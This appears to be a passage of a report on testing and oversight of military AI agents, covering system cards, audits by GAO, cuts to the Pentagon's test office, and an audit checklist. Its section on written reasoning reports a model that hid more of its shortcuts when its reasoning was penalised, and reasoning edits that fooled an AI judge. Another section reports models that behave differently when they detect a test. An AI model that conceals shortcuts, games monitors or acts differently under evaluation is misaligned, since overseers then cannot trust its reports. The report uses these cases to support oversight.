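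A developer's card leaves out what the customer adds to the product. Besides the model, the brigade's agent depends on its instructions, the intelligence database, the link to the drone and its stored notes. The model itself may also differ from the public one, because vendors supply special government versions such as ChatGPT Mil. If a government version has different safeguards, the public results on refusing harmful requests may not apply to it. A public card is also unlikely to give error rates for military tasks by season and terrain, or when an enemy plants false documents.

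Richard and colleagues cite a recommendation for fuller system cards that cover the whole assembled system. Someone in the government has to write that card, which should list the model version, instructions, tools, data sources and the state of the memory during the trials. Vendors can supply some of this information. Guidance the Pentagon issued in October 2026 lets buyers ask for system documentation and details of training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. But the guidance is mainly about political neutrality and factual accuracy, and buyers can adapt it to the risk, so it doesn't guarantee that testers will get what they need.

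### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and logging this text can help catch errors. If the brigade's agent writes "the database is down, so I'll assume this is the same tank as yesterday", a reviewer or a second model can spot the shortcut before the report goes out. But the model generates this text as output, not as a recording of how it reached its decision, and the text can leave out factors that mattered.

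Training can make the omissions worse. In the same October 2026 report, Google described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone who relied on the text would have seen an apparent improvement while missing more than a third of the shortcuts. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Military buyers should ask every vendor whether it penalises its models' written reasoning.

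Written reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who could influence the text might use this to get bad actions approved.

Units should still keep the agent's written reasoning, because any shortcut it admits there is valuable evidence. The lack of an admission is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Software that the agent can't alter should also log its actions, such as the searches it ran and the files it opened. If the reasoning mentions two sources but the log shows that the agent opened only one, a reviewer who compares them will find a problem that neither record would reveal alone.

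### Models that misjudge whether a test is real

Testers often tell a model that it is in an exercise, and the model may keep acting as if this were true when it isn't. If an agent is told to break into a simulated company, but someone has mistakenly connected the test network to the internet, the agent could attack a real company. Richard and colleagues note that in July 2026 two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed failures in their evaluation programmes, and that Anthropic's disclosure covered three real-world incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

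Military testers should first isolate the test network physically, rather than rely on instructing the agent to stay inside it. Armed forces also run exercises on the equipment they use in operations. If the brigade's agent stored the note "this is an exercise" in September and still had it in November, it might treat a real convoy as part of the exercise. Units should clear such notes before a mission and check that they are gone.

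Signs of an exercise can also make test results harder to interpret. A model may take risks in an apparent simulation that it would avoid in service, or it may behave better when there are signs that it is being graded. Testers could run the same tasks with and without signs of an exercise, on an isolated network in both cases, and compare the results. If the agent opens forbidden files in 2 per cent of runs under one condition and 12 per cent under the other, testers should report both figures and plan for the higher one.

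### Fielding early or waiting

Militaries have good reasons to field agents early. Enemies are adopting the same technology, and a unit that waits a year for a complete test would receive an outdated model. Testers also can't gather all the missing evidence before fielding, because an agent's memory and its users' habits develop only in service. Richard and colleagues therefore regard fielding an agent as a decision that officials have to keep making.

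The War on the Rocks commentary argues for building up testing before release. Operators who discover an agent's failures for themselves will stop trusting it and work around it, so a rushed release can slow adoption. Fluent text with exact coordinates may also persuade people more than it should. Some errors, such as a strike on the wrong building, can't be undone.

Staged limits can provide some of the benefits of both. Army Cyber Command began developing agents for its networks in April 2026 and decides task by task what they may do alone, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). In October its commander said that a human still checked all of their work. The command has published no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how demanding its standards are. Similarly, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*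 reports that the Pentagon treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve changes to safety-critical functions.

For the brigade's agent, the stages might be:

| What the agent may do | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|
| Draft reports that nobody uses, while analysts write their own | Reports as accurate as the analysts'; no forbidden action in 299 runs |
| Draft reports that an analyst checks against the sources | Analysts catch nearly all planted errors, including late in a shift |
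| Request extra drone passes without asking | A new operational test before any connection to targeting |

As with the armed drone's order to break off, 299 runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on tasks like those in the trial. At 20 tasks a day, the runs take 15 days. The second stage depends on analysts really checking the agent's work, so testers have to measure the analysts' checking as well as the agent's performance.

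The 30-day rule is compatible with these stages if the first stage counts as "deployed". Each new model would start by drafting reports that nobody uses, while the previous model kept doing the real work. The contract would have to keep the old model available during that stage, because vendors regularly withdraw old versions from their servers.

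## Who checks the work and what audits have found

A test report on a military AI system needs an independent reader even if the developer is honest. Suppose a developer reports that a vehicle-labelling aid got 190 labels out of 200 right, or 95 per cent, but leaves out another 30 sightings because the camera lens was dirty. The developer could reasonably call those a camera problem, but lenses also get dirty in war. If the aid got ten of the 30 right, its score across all the sightings would be 200 out of 230, or 87 per cent. A test report depends on many such judgements, and an independent reader with access to the trial records can ask about them.

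### Who checks in the United States

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the Pentagon divides responsibility for testing in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). The table lists the main independent readers and adds the department's Inspector General.

| Who | What they do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Service test agencies, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command | Plan and run operational tests | They belong to the service that wants the system |
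| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Approves operational test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate | The office follows only the programmes on its oversight list |
| Inspector General | Checks whether the department's offices follow the rules and manage programmes well | Examines management more than equipment |
| GAO | Audits programmes and policies | It doesn't run the tests, and it can only recommend changes |
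| Congress | Writes testing laws, sets budgets and asks for audits | Relies on the others for technical evidence |

The brigade's labelling aid would probably be too small to count as a major programme, but the Director's office could still add it to the oversight list. If the office didn't, the army's own test command would be the last independent body to examine the aid before analysts used it, if anyone asked the command to.

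Responses to recommendations can also be incomplete. In an earlier review, GAO asked the Pentagon to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce. The department sent a plan in August 2024 but had provided nothing further by September 2025.

### The October 2026 review of responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The approach builds on the five ethical principles of 2020. A 2021 memorandum added six tenets, and a 2022 plan set out 64 lines of effort to put them into practice.

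GAO surveyed ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them: the five armed services, three agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which also gives most of these results:

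| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 offices had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 didn't know |
| Requirements that match the six tenets | 4 had none |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |

In the first row, the four offices that had identified no risks may be a greater worry than those that had, because identifying risks is part of an office's job. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, as the review's director, Alissa Czyz, explains in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Czyz also points out that the tenets come from a memorandum, not a binding instruction, so the four projects without matching requirements had not necessarily broken a rule.

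The uncertainty about monitoring is more troubling. Since December 2024 the department's manual on testing AI has required each programme's test strategy to include a monitoring plan. Six months later, three officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone would monitor their systems. The manual may not cover all three projects, but officials who don't know whether a plan exists are unlikely to have budgeted for one.

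The ten projects are a small share of the department's AI work. Officials counted 378 AI use cases in February 2026 and thought the true number was higher. GAO warns against generalising from the survey. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share from 11 to 60 per cent. Officials were also describing their own projects, and the seven who expected monitoring were making a forecast.

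GAO's findings about the department as a whole don't depend on the survey sample. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were incomplete, Military Times reports. The office that runs the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department said cooperation could have eased problems they had during that gap. The Department of Defense told the council to adopt a charter in 2022, but four years later it still had none, and GAO warned that the council could stop meeting again.

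These administrative failures don't show that any particular system works badly, and a fully staffed office with a charter could still approve an aid that fails over snow. Two of the survey's smaller findings may matter more to testers. Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force complained it could learn too little about the data and algorithms behind vendors' proprietary models, and that the Marine Corps complained the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks. The Air Force complaint suggests that the contract problems described earlier also occur in practice.

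The department agreed to both of GAO's recommendations, which were to give the council a charter and deal with the office's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was restructuring.

### The cuts to the test office

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, covers the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Military Times reports that in May 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. Posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

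The office's oversight list shrank too, from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The cuts don't explain every removal, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Posts fell by 64 per cent but programmes by only 35 per cent, so programmes per post rose from 2.1 to 3.8. This is a crude measure of workload, because the posts include administrative staff but not military staff or contractors.

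The office may now have fewer people who know how to question the test plan for a new kind of AI system. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on systems outside their own fields. The reorganisation abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, though it added units for cyber and space. The end of one support contract also disrupted the action officers' access to test data for about two months.

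The action officers said the cuts made units more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, but GAO didn't identify a weapon where this had happened. That is weaker evidence than a failed system would be, and much of it comes from staff whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. However, an office with fewer people looking for faults will find fewer of them, so the lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring.

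Action officers were also worried that the services could use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps, to avoid operational and live fire tests that the law would otherwise require. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. GAO made no formal recommendations, but raised the question of whether Congress should write middle-tier programmes into the office's legal authority. Congress had told the office to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing. The report was due 60 days after the 2026 appropriations act became law, but the office had still not submitted it in May.

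### Speed against scrutiny

In a November 2025 speech, Hegseth gave the department's reason for accepting such risks: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is roughly the chance of spending money on something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the chance that troops die or fail in their mission, for example because equipment they needed arrived too late.

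Delay is a serious problem. In June 2025 GAO found that the average expected time for 79 major programmes to deliver their first capabilities was about 12 years, compared with ten years for a similar group in 2019. An AI model that took 12 years to reach its users would be useless long before then. Even shorter delays matter. If a counter-drone system would save two lives a month, 12 people it could have saved would die during a six-month wait for a test.

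But the exchange Hegseth proposed works only if somebody finds the failures before combat. A prototype that crashes on a test range loses the department money, but if nobody tests it and the same fault appears in battle, the acquisition risk has become an operational risk. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for building many prototypes and dropping the bad ones early than for cutting the tests that show which ones are bad.

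It is also unclear how much of the 12 years is due to testing. GAO argues that the underlying cause of delays is usually an unrealistic plan that assumed the system would do well in tests, though programme offices often blame the problems that tests uncover. If GAO is right, skipping a test would leave those problems in place and hide them from the people who have to fix them.

GAO also found that the old way of testing, late and reactively, helps users understand a weapon's limitations but does little to speed its delivery. The department's policies for its two most expensive acquisition routes, including the middle tier, largely omitted practices that leading companies use, such as bringing testers in early and testing in short cycles. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In November 2025 it also ordered a reduction in test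 oversight. Early testers can save time by finding faults while they are easy to fix, so the department could speed up delivery and still keep independent tests.

Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the test office's last two directors before the cuts, replied directly to the department in *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*. Like the WestExec report of 2020, they argue that testing speeds up adoption by building trust. They also warn that a demonstration or a contractor's report can create false confidence that a weapon is ready, and say that operational tests have repeatedly exposed critical flaws that others missed. They support more automation in testing, but fear that the Pentagon is cutting its human testers before reliable tools exist to replace them.

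Schmidt and Guertin used to run the office they are defending, and their point about trust has a weakness. In the West Point experiment, merely describing an adviser as tested made cadets follow it more often, so a hurried test might win commanders' trust as quickly as a thorough one. The better reason for independent testing is that it gives commanders good grounds for trusting a system.

### What the Pentagon can waive

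The January 2026 AI strategy, which also set the 30-day target for fielding new models, created a Barrier Removal Board. According to War on the Rocks, the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that aren't set by statute.

This limit protects only some AI testing. The board can't waive the requirement that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approve operational test plans for major programmes, because it is set by statute. But the department wrote its own manual on testing AI, so the board could presumably waive the manual's rules on withheld test data, model cards and monitoring plans. Those rules make up most of the detailed requirements specific to AI.

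Some barriers should be removed. The commentary in War on the Rocks reports that it can take 12 to 18 months to get one system approved as secure enough for a government network, which makes little sense for models that change every few weeks. It supports removing such obstacles, but argues that the board's waivers can't make up for a shortage of testers, computers and data. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance one of its four priorities but didn't name an office to do the work or direct any money to it. The department relies on vendors' own benchmarks for general-purpose models. It also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, so outsiders have little evidence of what the faster approach has achieved.

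The strategy also changed the meaning of "Responsible AI," which GAO reports now includes using models free from vendors' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A future audit could therefore find a project fully compliant for reasons unrelated to how well it was tested.

A waiver can still be sensible. If the brigade needs the labelling aid next week, an official could waive the night trials and field the aid for daytime use in the desert. The waiver should name the missing trials, the reason, the official who signed it and the date it expires. The analysts' card should still state that nobody has tested the aid at night, because its performance there remains unknown.

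### How failures become public

Outsiders often learn about failed tests by accident. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes two crashes in November 2025 of the Altius, a drone that Anduril had called battle-ready. One fell 8,000 feet (about 2,400 metres) at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and another spiralled to the ground in a separate test. Reuters learned of both from a previously unreported Air Force test summary. A video on a veteran's Instagram account revealed that Anduril's Ghost X helicopter drone had crashed during an army exercise in Germany.

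Anduril called the incidents "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests and said failure was a natural and intentional part of development. After Reuters contacted it, the company published its own account of problems with both drones and with its Lattice software. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Semafor that companies that disrupt an industry should expect rivals to look for ways to knock them down.

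Much of this answer is fair, since a developer that never crashes a prototype is probably not testing it hard enough. It is less convincing for a product already in use, as the Altius was: Anduril first sent the drones to Ukraine in 2023. Neither side provided the figures needed to settle the matter. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 10 per cent in 20 flights but 1 per cent in 200, and Reuters couldn't find out how many test flights had failed. Anduril said the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but didn't give the results of those flights.

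We can also learn little about AI from the reported faults. Anduril attributed the crash in Germany to a rotor. The early Ghost's trouble in Ukraine is more relevant because it arose outside the conditions the company had planned for. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that Anduril had misjudged how terrain and Russian jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans. Anduril said that everyone had problems with jamming at the time, and that a later model showed the company had learned from them.

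An army spokesman told Reuters that the Ghost X had performed strongly in cold, hot and high-altitude conditions, but that its power management needed work in extreme cold. Users need this kind of detail. A unit bound for the Arctic could act on it, but could do much less with a video of a crash or a company's total of flying hours. Press reports favour dramatic failures and company statements favour successes, so neither can replace a routine summary of trials that gives the number of attempts, the conditions and the results.

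### British and NATO practice

Britain relies more on senior officials within its defence organisations. Its 2024 policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), led each part of the Ministry of Defence to nominate a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. Each officer must submit an annual statement on how the organisation governs AI, with evidence that others can audit. Novel, contentious or high-risk uses may need approval from very senior officials or ministers.

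An American project could benefit from naming one person to answer for its AI every year. But the British officers don't test or certify systems, and they belong to the organisations they report on. An ethics panel with members from universities, industry and civil society provides some outside challenge, but it advises and doesn't test equipment.

The ministry's public report acknowledges problems in general terms. It describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as at a "formative stage" and identifies a shortage of qualified people as the biggest problem in all the officers' statements. It also reports inconsistent contract terms and suggests using model cards when buying AI. But it gives no test results, number of AI projects or count of unfinished tasks, so readers can't compare it with GAO's figures or tell whether Britain is doing better. GAO's review looks harsher partly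 because an outside auditor asked specific questions and published the answers.

NATO has concentrated on common principles and standards. Its 2021 AI strategy set out six principles of responsible use, including reliability and traceability, and in 2022 it created a Data and AI Review Board to help apply them. Members still buy and test most of their own equipment, so applying the principles depends largely on national testers. If the brigade receives vehicle labels from an ally's drone, it should ask for the ally's test results in each condition, because a shared commitment to reliability doesn't mean the software works over snow.

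### A checklist for judging a programme

An auditor, a legislative aide or a commander's staff can use the questions below to judge whether a programme has done the work. They should ask to see documents rather than accept assurances. They should not add the answers into a score, because good paperwork on ten questions can't make up for a test set that the developer chose. Someone with time for only three questions should ask who held the test data, what the results were in each condition, and what nobody has tested.

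| Ask for | Good sign | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement | It names a task, conditions, a measure and a threshold | "All weather" or "as good as a human" |
| The testers' access | The contract gives them data, logs and the exact model, or the report states what they lacked | They could only send queries, and the report doesn't mention it |
| The record of one wrong output | The team can replay it and find where the error began | Nobody knows which version was running |
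| The source of the test data | Independent testers withheld it from the developer | The developer chose it |
| Results | Each condition has its own count and interval | One overall score |
| Trials left out of the results | A list with reasons | "Valid trials only", with no list |
| Untested conditions | They also appear on the operators' card | A blank space |
| Trials with typical users | Testers measured how often users accepted wrong outputs | Users said that they liked the system |
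| The monitoring plan | A named person, an alarm level and a first response, all tried out in a drill | "The system will be monitored" |
| Retest triggers | The programme set them in advance and has acted on one | It has called every change minor |
| Waivers | Each has a reason, a signature and an expiry date | Nobody keeps a list |
| The independent assessment | It records a disagreement and how the programme responded | Only the vendor and the programme office signed it |
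| For an AI agent, the state of its memory and tools in the trials | Units can compare the fielded agent with a frozen copy | The report names only the model |

When secrecy prevents an outsider from seeing the answers, the outsider can still ask which independent person with the right clearance has read them, and when.
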